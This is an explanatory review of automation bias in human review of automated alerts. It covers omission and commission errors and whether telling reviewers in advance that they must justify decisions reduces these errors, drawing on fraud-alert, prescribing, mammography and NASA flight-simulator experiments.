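# Pre-decision accountability and automation bias in human review of automated alerts

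## Automated alerts, human reviewers and two kinds of error

Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It arises where software picks out the cases that need attention and a person decides what to do about them. Banks use this arrangement for suspicious payments, hospitals for scans and prescriptions, and airlines for engine faults. The person is there partly to catch the software's mistakes, but experiments since the 1990s have shown that people often miss problems the software did not flag and often follow it when it is wrong.

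An organisation can try two apparently simple remedies. It can tell people beforehand that they will have to justify their decisions, which psychologists call pre-decision accountability, or it can make them record a judgement of the case before they see the software's output. It is still unclear whether either remedy reduces the two errors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

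### The path of a case

An *aid* is an automated system that gives a person alerts or recommendations. An *alert* is a message from the aid that a case needs attention, with or without advice on what to do. The *reviewer* is the person who decides the case, whether or not the aid flagged it.

In bank payment systems, a statistical model gives each payment a risk score, business rules combine the score with other considerations, and a payment that meets the conditions triggers an alert. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a process in which the alert goes first to the customer, mostly through a phone app or a message, and then to a fraud specialist if the customer does not respond. When specialists cannot keep up, the bank drops the alerts they have not resolved or sometimes moves them to a backlog.

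Other payment systems route payments by risk score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes one that automatically approved very low-risk payments and declined very high-risk ones, so analysts saw mainly the payments in between. An analyst could approve a payment, reject it, or escalate it to a more senior colleague, who would typically do further research or contact the customer.

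A mammogram takes a different route. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe breast screening in which clinicians examine the X-ray images and software marks areas they might otherwise overlook. The marks are only prompts to look, with no diagnostic value, and the clinician decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In electronic prescribing, by contrast, the alert cuts into the work itself. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a simulated system in which a warning appeared as soon as the user had entered a risky drug. The user then either removed the drug or overrode the warning and gave a reason. (An *override* is any decision that goes against the aid's recommendation.)

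An important difference between these settings is that the clinician sees every image, whether or not the software marked it, while the payment analyst mostly works through a queue of alerts. A trained person therefore still looks at the image when the software misses a cancer, but quite possibly nobody looks at the payment when it misses a fraud.

### Omission and commission

An *omission error* is a failure to respond to a real problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A *commission error* is following a wrong alert or recommendation even though better evidence against it was available. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots in automated cockpits, attributed both errors to people's habit of using the aid's signals as a mental shortcut, a "heuristic replacement" for their own careful search.

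Following an automated aid when it is wrong is a commission error, even if the person omits something as a result. In the prescribing study, for example, a participant who left out a safe drug because of a false warning made a commission error.

The definition also requires that the reviewer had better evidence available. If an analyst blocks a payment on a wrong alert and nothing else in the file pointed the other way, that is bad luck rather than a commission error. It is a commission error if the screen also shows two years of identical monthly payments to the same landlord and the analyst blocks this month's anyway. Checking an alert against evidence that does not come from the aid is called *verification*. A reviewer who makes a commission error has skipped verification, done it badly, or given the result too little weight.

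Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how the British Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong, people accepted its figures and preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

Automation bias is distinct from several related terms, including trust and overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. A programmer who accepts faulty code from a language model has overrelied on it, whether or not she trusts it. Trust and overreliance are only loosely linked, because people also rely on tools to save time or effort.

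*Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Alberdi and colleagues object that calling operators complacent passes judgement on them and encourages designers to respond with training and exhortation, when the cause may lie in the tool. Their mammography research gives this objection some support, because readers could show signs of automation bias while saying they mistrusted the software. The definition used here at least measures checking against the system's reliability rather than the reviewer's attitude. An aid that almost never fails warrants little checking, so a reviewer who rarely checks it and misses its one failure was not necessarily complacent.

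### A running example

The examples from here on use an invented bank that handles 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its automated aid correctly flags 90 of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 495 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The reviewers therefore receive 585 alerts. *Precision*, the share of alerts that are correct, is 90 divided by 585, or about 15%. It is this low even though the aid finds nine frauds in ten and wrongly flags only one honest payment in twenty. Honest payments outnumber frauds by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. The figure is plausible. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) described it as not uncommon for only one in five payments declared fraudulent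 to actually be fraud.

Commission errors can occur only among the 495 honest payments that triggered an alert, where the reviewer may wrongly block a customer. Omission errors can occur only among the 10 frauds that did not trigger one. A reviewer can also let a fraud through by dismissing one of the 90 correct alerts, but neither term covers this error because it comes from giving the aid too little weight.

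The 10 missed frauds are among the 9,415 payments that never appear in the review queue. A reviewer who opened those payments at random would go through about 850 honest ones, on average, before reaching the first fraud. Checking the 585 alerts more carefully would not uncover any of the 10. A remedy that works only on the cases a reviewer already has open can therefore reduce this bank's commission errors but not its omission errors.

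### Measuring the two errors

People miss things without any help from software. If analysts with no aid would have missed six of those ten frauds anyway, it would be wrong to put all ten down to automation bias. Researchers therefore take the error rate on cases where the aid is wrong and subtract the error rate of people who work on the same cases without an aid:

*Omission effect* = share of unflagged problems that people miss with the aid − share of the same problems that people miss without it

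*Commission effect* = share of wrongly flagged cases in which people take the wrong action with the aid − share of the same cases in which people take that action without it

Lyell and colleagues provide figures for both. They gave 120 medical students a series of prescribing tasks, each with one genuinely dangerous order in it. Where the aid failed to warn of the dangerous order, students missed it 77.8% of the time. With no aid they missed it 49.1% of the time, so the omission effect was 28.7 percentage points. Where the aid raised a false alarm over a safe drug, students left that drug out 64.3% of the time, against 7.4% with no aid, a commission effect of 56.9 points. The first subtraction changes the picture more than the second: nearly half of the dangerous orders got past students who had no aid to lean on. (More than half of these students rated their own knowledge of medicines as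 only fair, and practising doctors might well produce other numbers.)

Neither difference measures whether the aid is worth having, because an aid that causes some errors when it is wrong can still prevent many when it is right. When it warned correctly, the same students missed only 8.3% of the dangerous orders. A bank or hospital has to weigh both effects by how often the aid is right or wrong.

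The commission formula does not fit every task. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a simulated flying task, Skitka found that people with an aid missed more of the same events than people without one. For commission errors, she gave only a raw count. Such an error meant obeying a directive from the aid that the instruments contradicted, so people without an aid could not make one. The formula is easier to apply to payments and prescriptions, because an analyst can block an honest payment without an alert.

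Some studies use each person as their own comparison. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. The study counted automation bias as cases where wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct first answer, which happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure is not comparable with the 56.9 points from the prescribing study, because its denominator includes assessments where the advice was right and because each expert had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Committing first is one of the two remedies under examination, so the method of measurement may itself have reduced the error.

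Omission errors are also easy to overlook. In much of the recent literature on AI advice, *overreliance* means accepting a wrong output, which covers only commission errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the United States Military Academy with the general public, coded automation bias as following incorrect advice. It could not measure omissions because respondents had no chance to correct anything before the advice appeared. Results from such a design apply to the bank's 495 false alerts but not to its 10 missed frauds.

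### Accountability, and two meanings of "justify beforehand"

*Accountability* is the expectation of having to explain and justify one's judgement to someone else. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, divide this expectation into three beliefs: that an audience may evaluate the decision, that the person may have to explain it, and that some reward or sanction depends on the result. Accountability in this sense is a state of mind, so it can exist even if no evaluation takes place. A supervisor who occasionally asks "why did you clear this one?" may create a lot of it, while a handbook rule that no analyst has read creates none.

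Responsibility, legal liability and pay are often called accountability too. An analyst may feel responsible for getting every payment right even if nobody will ever ask her about it, though Hall and colleagues note that some of the literature uses "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably. Legal liability determines who must pay compensation or face punishment, and it can fall on the bank without anyone questioning the analyst. Pay causes the most confusion when reading the experiments. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most studies of accountability for how one decided promised participants an interview, whereas some studies of accountability for results paid a bonus for good results. A bonus gives a person a reason to be right but nobody to explain herself to, so an experiment that finds no benefit from bonuses has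 not thereby tested accountability.

The phrase "justify before the decision" can refer to two different procedures. In one, an analyst at the invented bank learns from her manager on Monday that an auditor will pick some of this week's decisions and ask her to explain them. When she then opens a payment, she still sees the alert and the risk score at once, so the order of the information has not changed. This procedure is *pre-decision accountability*, because she knows before she sees the evidence and forms a view that she may have to defend her decision.

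Now suppose the manager announces nothing, but the software hides the score until the analyst has entered her own view of the payment. This is *judgement before the alert*. It changes the order of the information, and she may have no reason to think anyone will ever read what she typed. Designers call such a step a cognitive forcing function, an obstacle that makes people think at a chosen moment. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives deciding before seeing the recommendation as an example. Some versions make the first judgement binding. In the screening programme that Alberdi and colleagues studied, a reader who had decided to recall a woman before seeing the software's marks was not supposed to reverse that decision afterwards.

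In most of the classic experiments, participants first learned that they would have to explain their judgements, then saw the material and made them. The results are evidence about the effect of the auditor's visit, but writers on oversight sometimes wrongly cite them to support hiding the score. Hiding the score is also harder in an alert queue than in mammography. The analyst knows that the aid has flagged every payment in the queue, so the bank would have to mix in unflagged payments or withhold only the score and the reasons.

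An organisation can do both at once, but the two may conflict. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work shaped much of this field, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. One of his conditions for those that do is that people feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. An analyst who has recorded a first judgement of "honest" and expects an audit has a motive to examine the payment closely, but once the alert appears, she also has a motive to explain it away to justify that judgement.

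## How expecting to justify a decision changes judgement

Most of what psychologists know about accountability comes from experiments that involved no automated aid. Participants gave political opinions, weighed evidence from a criminal case or guessed how strangers would answer a questionnaire, and some expected to explain their answers afterwards. This expectation changed their thinking in very different ways, depending on what they knew about the audience and whether they had already taken a position.

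### Conformity, self-criticism and self-defence

Tetlock explains these differences by assuming that people avoid mental effort when they can. Suppose an analyst at the invented bank has no view of a payment yet, but knows her manager thinks the bank blocks too many customers. The easiest course is to lean towards approving the payment, because a decision the manager already agrees with needs little defence. If the manager were known to trust the aid, the analyst would lean towards accepting the alert for the same reason. Tetlock calls this short cut the *acceptability heuristic*.

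If a reviewer does not know what her manager thinks about a payment alert, she cannot simply adopt the manager's view. She may then look for objections a critic could raise and test her own view against them, which Tetlock calls *pre-emptive self-criticism*. If she has already blocked the payment, she is likely to spend most of her effort finding reasons why she was right, which is known as *defensive bolstering*.

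Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, looked for all three responses in one experiment. They asked 325 participants for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions in a taped conversation with another participant, whom they knew to be consistently liberal, knew to be consistently conservative, or whose politics they did not know. The experimenters also varied whether participants wrote down their thoughts before or after marking their position on a scale.

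Two coders then scored the written thoughts for *integrative complexity*, on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1. Someone who thought that certain crimes cry out for it, but worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3. Higher scores required some account of how the competing considerations fit together. The averages were:

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
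|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they did not know the audience's views and had not yet taken a position. After taking a position, those who expected a conversation wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts than those who expected anonymity. Anonymous participants scored about the same whether they wrote their thoughts before or after taking a position, so commitment alone did not produce this bolstering.

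Participants who wrote down their thoughts before marking their position shifted their opinions towards those of the partner they expected. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers were more liberal, they averaged 4.80 if they were anonymous, 5.49 if they expected a liberal partner and 4.37 if they expected a conservative one. Participants who marked their position straight away hardly shifted at all, although Tetlock and his co-authors had suspected that conformity was close to automatic. They concluded that participants had tried to see the issue as their partner would and had come to share some of that view. Extra time to think therefore does not protect against conformity, and in this experiment it seems to have made conformity possible.

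The gains in complexity were small. Even the highest-scoring group averaged well below the score for seeing two sides of an issue. Questions about the death penalty also have no correct answer, so we cannot tell from the scores whether anyone's judgement improved.

The bolstering result matters more for the design of a review step, because every accountable participant knew about the conversation before taking a position. This did not stop people from defending their position once they had marked it. An analyst who records a first judgement and expects an audit is in a similar situation, although the participants received no new evidence after committing themselves and only had to prepare a defence.

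### Warning people before or after they see the evidence

Tetlock had already tested the timing of the warning in a 1983 paper, *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*. Participants read evidence from a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Some read the incriminating evidence first, and others the favourable evidence. The order should make no difference, but people often give too much weight to what they learn early, which psychologists call a *primacy effect*.

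Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, summarise a study in which participants read evidence and judged whether a defendant was guilty. One group did not expect to justify their verdict, a second learned before reading the evidence that they would have to, and a third learned this only after reading it. The first and third groups were more inclined to see the defendant as guilty when the incriminating evidence came first. The order made no difference to the second group, and knowing in advance also improved their memory of the evidence.

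The people who saw the evidence before being told they would have to justify their verdict still had good reason to be careful when they gave it, but the late warning did not help them. The benefit of an early warning must therefore come from how people take in the evidence. If that holds for payments, an unannounced audit on Friday cannot have improved Tuesday's decisions, although it may improve next week's. An alert is also often the first thing an analyst learns about a payment, so any tendency to hold on to first impressions would make the analyst more likely to agree with the alert.

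Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, used the same three groups on a task with correct answers. They showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the same people's answers to another 16. Participants who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their predictions made more accurate ones than either of the other groups. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. For anyone interested in alerts, this is stronger evidence than the complexity scores, because it shows people getting more answers right. It still involved no automated aid, so nobody had to resist a wrong recommendation. (The first researchers to try that used flight simulators.)

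Telling people that a task is important does not seem to be a substitute for holding them accountable. Tetlock and colleagues point out that raising the importance of a prediction task increased overconfidence, while accountability reduced it. A poster about the cost of fraud might make fraud analysts more confident without improving their judgement.

Later work on first impressions has had mixed results. In an experiment modelled on a classic study, researchers in the Accountable Governance project gave professional regulators and students a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' recall, and they showed no bias towards the most recent evidence. This is some evidence that the effect is not confined to students.

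Smith (2009), in *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability*, found no such benefit. Participants watched film of an ultimate frisbee player whose performance either declined or improved, then rated the player's ability. Their first impressions influenced the final rating whether or not they were accountable. In another of Smith's experiments, only the people who most liked to think showed this primacy effect, which fits poorly with the idea that more thought removes it. Asking for a rating after every clip, instead of one at the end, did remove the effect.

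Even that does not apply consistently to other tasks. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people the evidence in a criminal case. People who judged each side's evidence as a whole showed no order effect. People who gave a judgement after every item favoured whichever side came last, putting the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution finished and 48% when the defence did. First impressions evidently do not have a consistent effect that accountability can reliably remove. The 1983 result is good evidence that a warning must come early to work, but weaker evidence that an early warning will work on a new task.

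### The conditions for useful accountability

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to find out when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that it is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought under these conditions:

- People learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion.
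- They do not know the audience's views.
- They believe the audience wants an accurate answer.
- They believe it cares about how they reached the answer more than about a particular result.
- They believe it is reasonably well informed.
- They accept that it has a legitimate reason to ask.

The experiments above explain why the warning has to be early and the audience's views unknown. The audience also needs to be well informed, because an analyst who expects a questioner with no knowledge of fraud can get by with any explanation that sounds plausible. Organisations may perhaps more easily overlook the need for analysts to see the audience as legitimate. Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, quotes the review's warning that people who see an audience as illegitimate may assert their own views even more vigorously or lose interest in the task. Analysts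 who think an audit exists to find someone to blame might well do either.

In the same interview Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards the audience's view and return to their earlier view once the audience has gone. A bank that measured its analysts' performance only during an audit could mistake such a shift for a lasting improvement.

Few workplaces meet all of these conditions for long. An experimenter can keep the audience's opinions secret for an hour, but a bank's analysts will have a fair idea of what the auditor likes after two or three audits. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested professionals from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

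Employees may also answer to several people who want different things. At the invented bank, the head of fraud might want fewer losses while the head of customer service wants fewer blocked payments. Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, presented 270 Dutch regulators with such situations. Conflict between demands mattered more than the number of people making them. It affected how likely the regulators were to seek help and to procrastinate, and procrastination would be a problem in a queue of 585 alerts.

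A later review gives a more favourable impression. In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) gathered 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and reported many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour. They also cautioned that the findings do not always transfer to public administration.

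The two reviews conflict less than they appear to. Lerner and Tetlock asked which kinds of accountability help, while the later review surveyed effects on everything from negotiation to job performance. Many of the experiments in the later review probably met several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions by design, since experimenters tend to describe the audience only vaguely. Of the psychological research it covered, 83% took place in laboratories and 73% used student samples. The review also drew on published work, where experiments that found no effect are less likely to appear. The experiments are numerous enough that it is hard to doubt that accountability can improve judgement, but they are a poor guide to how often it does so in an office where everyone knows the manager's opinions.

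### Answering for the process or for the outcome

*Process accountability* means having to justify how one reached a decision, as when an auditor asks an analyst which records she checked before approving a payment. *Outcome accountability* means having to answer for how the decision turned out, as when a manager asks her why she missed three frauds last month.

Most of the experiments favour process accountability. In one experiment, summarised by Patil and colleagues, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that it made people's probability judgements better calibrated. An analyst is well calibrated if about 30% of the payments to which she gives a 30% chance of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. One proposed explanation is that people held to good results feel more stress but get no guidance on how to achieve them. People who answer only for their process can feel safe as long as they follow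 a defensible method.

An experiment by de Langhe and colleagues (2011) complicates this preference. As Patil and colleagues describe it, outcome accountability lowered performance on simple tasks that people could work through analytically, but raised it on tasks where they had to consider the clues together because the meaning of one depended on the others. Fraud review has elements of both. Checking whether a payee's account is new is simple, but the meaning of a large payment to a new account depends on whether the customer is buying a house that week or has just had a call from a stranger.

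Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) also note that, for reasons that remain unclear, process accountability does not help on tasks people solve by comparing a case with others they remember. Experienced analysts presumably judge many alerts this way.

Patil and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the laboratory results. Participants who had to justify their process usually didn't know which methods the interviewer would approve of, so they had to find one they could defend to almost anyone. But an employer normally publishes its approved methods. An analyst with a ten-point checklist knows what the auditor wants to see, and she can conform to the checklist as participants in the 1989 experiment conformed to a liberal partner. If the checklist leaves out something important, process accountability may discourage her from looking at it.

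Even small changes in wording may matter. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to "justify/defend your views" with asking them to help the questioner understand why they see things as they do. They suspect that many experiments treated the process groups in a friendlier way than the outcome groups, which could explain part of the difference between the groups.

Outcome accountability has practical problems of its own. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, give the example of managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next. The managers delivered steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, which hurt the company as a whole. Intelligence analysts, they note, could raise their accuracy scores by making more easy predictions. Fraud analysts could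 similarly pick the obvious alerts from the queue. Tetlock and Mellers still do not reject outcome accountability, because process accountability can become a ritual in which employees spend their effort on looking rigorous.

They also describe a limit that applies to both kinds. Some honest payments look exactly like frauds on the available evidence, and accountability cannot help an analyst tell them apart. It can, however, change which mistake she prefers to make. If her manager asks only about the frauds that got through, she can protect herself by blocking more payments. The bank would then record fewer missed frauds and might conclude that accountability had improved her judgement, when it had only made her block payments on weaker suspicion. To tell the difference, the bank also has to count the honest payments she blocks.

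### The dilution effect

A reviewer who is trying hard can also go wrong by taking too much into account. Earlier researchers had noticed that people make a less extreme prediction from a useful fact when it comes with irrelevant ones, which they called the *dilution effect*. If you know only that a student studies 31 hours a week, you will probably predict high grades. Learning that he is also cheerful and plays tennis will probably move your prediction closer to the average, although neither detail has anything to do with grades.

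Tetlock and Boettger suspected that accountability would make the dilution effect worse. Before showing 160 students any evidence, they told half of them to expect an interview about how they had used it. The other half expected complete confidentiality. Each student then read about Robert, a student who worked either 3 or 31 hours a week, and predicted his grade average on a scale where the typical student scored 3.0. They also read about David, a psychotherapy patient, and rated how likely he was to be a child abuser on an 11-point scale with 6 as the average. David had either violent fantasies and a drinking problem, or a wish to adopt a second child and a record of volunteering at a school.

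Some students received only these facts. Others also learned, for example, that Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months or that David had injured his back skiing. Tetlock and Boettger had tested these extra facts beforehand and used only those that at least 80% of raters considered worthless for the prediction. They also told the students they could ignore anything they did not find useful.

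The table gives the average distance between the students' predictions and the midpoint of the scale. A large number means the students drew strong conclusions from the evidence.

| | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert's grades, not accountable | 0.58 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Robert's grades, accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 | 82% |
| David's risk, not accountable | 2.35 | 1.45 | 38% |
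| David's risk, accountable | 2.55 | 0.45 | 82% |

Irrelevant facts weakened all the students' conclusions, but they weakened those of the accountable students, who expected an interview, by about four fifths. With the irrelevant facts added, accountable students who had learned that Robert worked 31 hours a week predicted nearly average grades for him.

Two comparisons suggest that the accountable students were not simply playing safe by making average predictions, which are easy to defend. When they had only the relevant facts, their predictions were no more cautious than those of the other students. When the additional facts were relevant and pointed the same way, their predictions were more extreme, at 3.65 points from the average for David, against 2.65 among students who were not accountable.

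The students' notes suggest that their predictions went wrong because accountability made them work harder on the evidence without making them better at telling which parts mattered. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial. A third thought occasional sport indicated high energy and therefore better grades. The complexity scores fit this explanation but account for only part of the effect.

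Tetlock and Boettger discuss an objection to calling the dilution effect a mistake. People do not mention irrelevant things in ordinary conversation, so the students could reasonably assume that the experimenters had included the information about tennis for a reason. The effect might then reflect this norm of conversation more than poor judgement. Tetlock and Boettger also expect the effect to disappear if the additional facts are absurd enough, such as news of methane storms on Jupiter.

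This objection does not help the bank much, because an analyst has the same reason to trust her screen. Somebody at the bank chose to display the customer's phone model and the time of day, so she may well assume they are relevant. Suppose the screen also shows that the receiving account was involved in two confirmed frauds last week. An analyst who expects an audit will probably read all of this information and try to reconcile it. The payment was made at lunchtime from the customer's usual phone, which looks normal, so she becomes less sure that it is fraud. The students' predictions moved towards the average case, and the average payment in her queue is legitimate. She might therefore dismiss one of the 90 correct alerts.

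Accountability could also lead to a wrong decision about the customer who pays the same landlord every month. A new phone and an unusual hour might lead a conscientious analyst to discount the payment history and construct an explanation in which somebody has taken over the account. If she blocks the payment, she makes a commission error that a lazier colleague might have avoided.

On the other hand, the accountable students made more use of additional facts when they were relevant. An audited analyst should likewise make better use of a screen that shows a few independent, informative records. The students' results suggest, but cannot confirm for payments, that the same warning will help when the screen is well chosen and do harm when it is cluttered.

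The alert is one of the items on the screen, and its value as evidence is hard to judge by intuition. At the invented bank, an alert raises the probability of fraud from 1% to about 15%, which is a large increase, but the payment is still probably legitimate. Nothing in these experiments suggests that expecting an interview would help the analyst work out this probability, so the bank would have to tell her.

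## Flight-simulator experiments on accountability and automation

Psychologists working with NASA in the 1990s were the first to test accountability on people using an automated aid. In a simulated flying task, people who expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than people who did not expect to be questioned. Airline pilots who received a similar warning did not improve significantly. The first result is the best direct evidence that pre-decision accountability reduces automation bias, but that experiment changed more than accountability. The pilots are also more like most reviewers than the first group was, because they do the work professionally.

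### The simulator task

The student experiments used software that NASA had developed to imitate the steering and monitoring work of an airline pilot. Skitka describes a computer screen with four parts:

- **Tracking.** One circle stood for the student's aircraft and another was a moving target. The student used a joystick to keep them together. This never stopped, and it demanded the most attention.
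- **Waypoints.** A pink square moved across a map past red and blue triangles. When it touched a triangle, the student pressed the button for that colour, as if radioing the aircraft's position.
- **Gauges.** These stayed in their normal range most of the time. If one entered a red zone, the student pressed its button, and if three did so together, a reset button.
- **The aid.** Messages in the remaining corner announced events on the map and gauges and recommended what to do.

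If nobody responded to a gauge, it returned to a safe value after ten seconds, so a student absorbed in tracking could miss an event and never know it had happened.

Each student flew eight flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds, during which 100 events in total required attention. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. It failed to announce six, and a student who missed one of these made an omission error. For the remaining six, it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, such as announcing that a gauge was in the red when it was not. Obeying such a directive was a commission error.

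Skitka told the students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but the gauges and the map were always accurate. If the aid and a gauge disagreed, the students knew to believe the gauge, and they could check it at a glance. A fraud analyst has no equally reliable source to check an alert against. The six events that the aid failed to announce were also visible on the student's screen, so in this respect the task is closer to reading mammograms than to working through the bank's queue of alerts.

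### Errors with and without the aid

Before asking whether accountability helps, Skitka needed to know how many errors the aid caused. She had 80 students fly the simulator, half of them with the aid and half without it. The averages were:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed (of 6) | 3.92 | not applicable |
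| Correct responses where the aid was right (of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, an omission effect of about 38 percentage points. The monitoring was easy without the aid, unlike the prescribing task that Lyell and colleagues set. The scoring was also lenient, because Skitka counted any response to an event, even pressing the wrong button, as noticing it.

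Commission errors were even more common. On average, students followed about 65% of the wrong directives, although they knew the instruments were always right. Only one student resisted all six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of the students followed every one.

In the discussion of her NASA report, Skitka puts the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events at 65%, but they made an average of 2.44 omission errors, which works out to 59% accuracy. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, the version she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, gives 59%. The 65% looks like a slip, perhaps a confusion with the share of wrong directives that the students followed, which was also 65%.

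Over the whole session, the students with the aid responded correctly to more events than those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on events where the aid was right, but lost about two on the unannounced events and about four, calculated from the totals, on the wrong directives. The net gain was five correct responses per hundred events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press article, omits this gain and treats the aided students' worse performance when the aid failed as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

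These figures also suggest roughly how accurate such an aid has to be. Each event the aid got right added about 0.13 correct responses, and each event it got wrong removed about 0.52. At those rates, the aid would have made the students worse off if it had been wrong on more than about one event in five. This assumes that they would have relied on a worse aid just as much, and that all mistakes matter equally. The second assumption is plainly false in a real cockpit, where missing one engine failure is far worse than missing several radio calls.

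The students with the aid seem to have gained nothing by relying on it instead of checking the gauges themselves. Their tracking was not significantly better than that of the students without an aid, and they rated the task as equally difficult and their own effort as equally great.

The students made errors by relying on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. It announced events correctly 94% of the time, and 94% of its directives were right, but the students estimated both figures at about 82%.

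A questionnaire after the flights gives some idea of which students made the most errors. The table shows how strongly their answers correlated with the two kinds of error, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Answer | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The aid let me off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| The aid helped me respond more accurately | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Estimated share of events the aid failed to announce | −0.32 | −0.28 |
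| Estimated share of directives that were wrong | −0.35 | −0.44 |

Students who felt they could off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds, and the link was strongest for wrong directives. If people stop checking because they feel the job is no longer theirs, telling them they will have to answer for it might get them to check again. But the correlation alone cannot establish that the feeling led to the errors, because the students answered after flying, and someone who had followed the aid for an hour might well conclude that she had handed over responsibility.

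Skitka's description of the results on perceived reliability appears to contradict her own table. She writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and she finds this hard to reconcile with the other correlations. In the table, however, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. She seems to have treated the estimated failure rate as a measure of reliability. If higher estimates instead reflect doubt about the aid, the correlations are consistent, since the students with more doubt made fewer errors. Perhaps doubt made them check, or perhaps those who checked anyway caught more of the aid's failures and came to doubt it. Only the estimates of wrong directives had a statistically significant correlation with errors, so this pattern is less certain than the one for responsibility.

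The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites aviation and monitoring studies of this kind to support the claim that people overlook what an automated system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice. It adds that the systems in those studies did not use AI.

### What people had to justify

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published their main test of accountability in 2000, as *Accountability and Automation Bias*. They divided 181 people into five groups. Members of four groups expected to justify some aspect of their performance, and the fifth served as a comparison:

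| What the group expected to justify | Effect on automation bias |
|---|---|
| Overall performance | Fewer errors |
| Accuracy of responses | Fewer errors |
| Speed of responses | No improvement |
| Tracking | No improvement |
| Nothing, because the experimenters said they were not recording performance | Comparison group |

The two successful groups made fewer omission errors as well as fewer commission errors, so accountability must have made them look at the gauges and the map more often or more carefully. Nervousness about pressing the wrong button could have reduced commission errors by making people press fewer buttons, but they would then have missed more of the unannounced events.

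Earlier work by the same researchers fits this explanation. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes one experiment with students and another with commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was working correctly, and they made fewer errors. This finding is about how accountable participants felt, rather than what the experimenters had told them, and the difference matters a good deal for the pilots.

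The failure of the other two warnings is not surprising. Someone who must justify her speed has a reason to follow the aid immediately, because checking a gauge takes time. Someone who must justify her tracking has a reason to watch the two circles and rely on the aid for the rest of the screen. Both groups may have worked hard, but not at the checks that would have caught the aid's mistakes.

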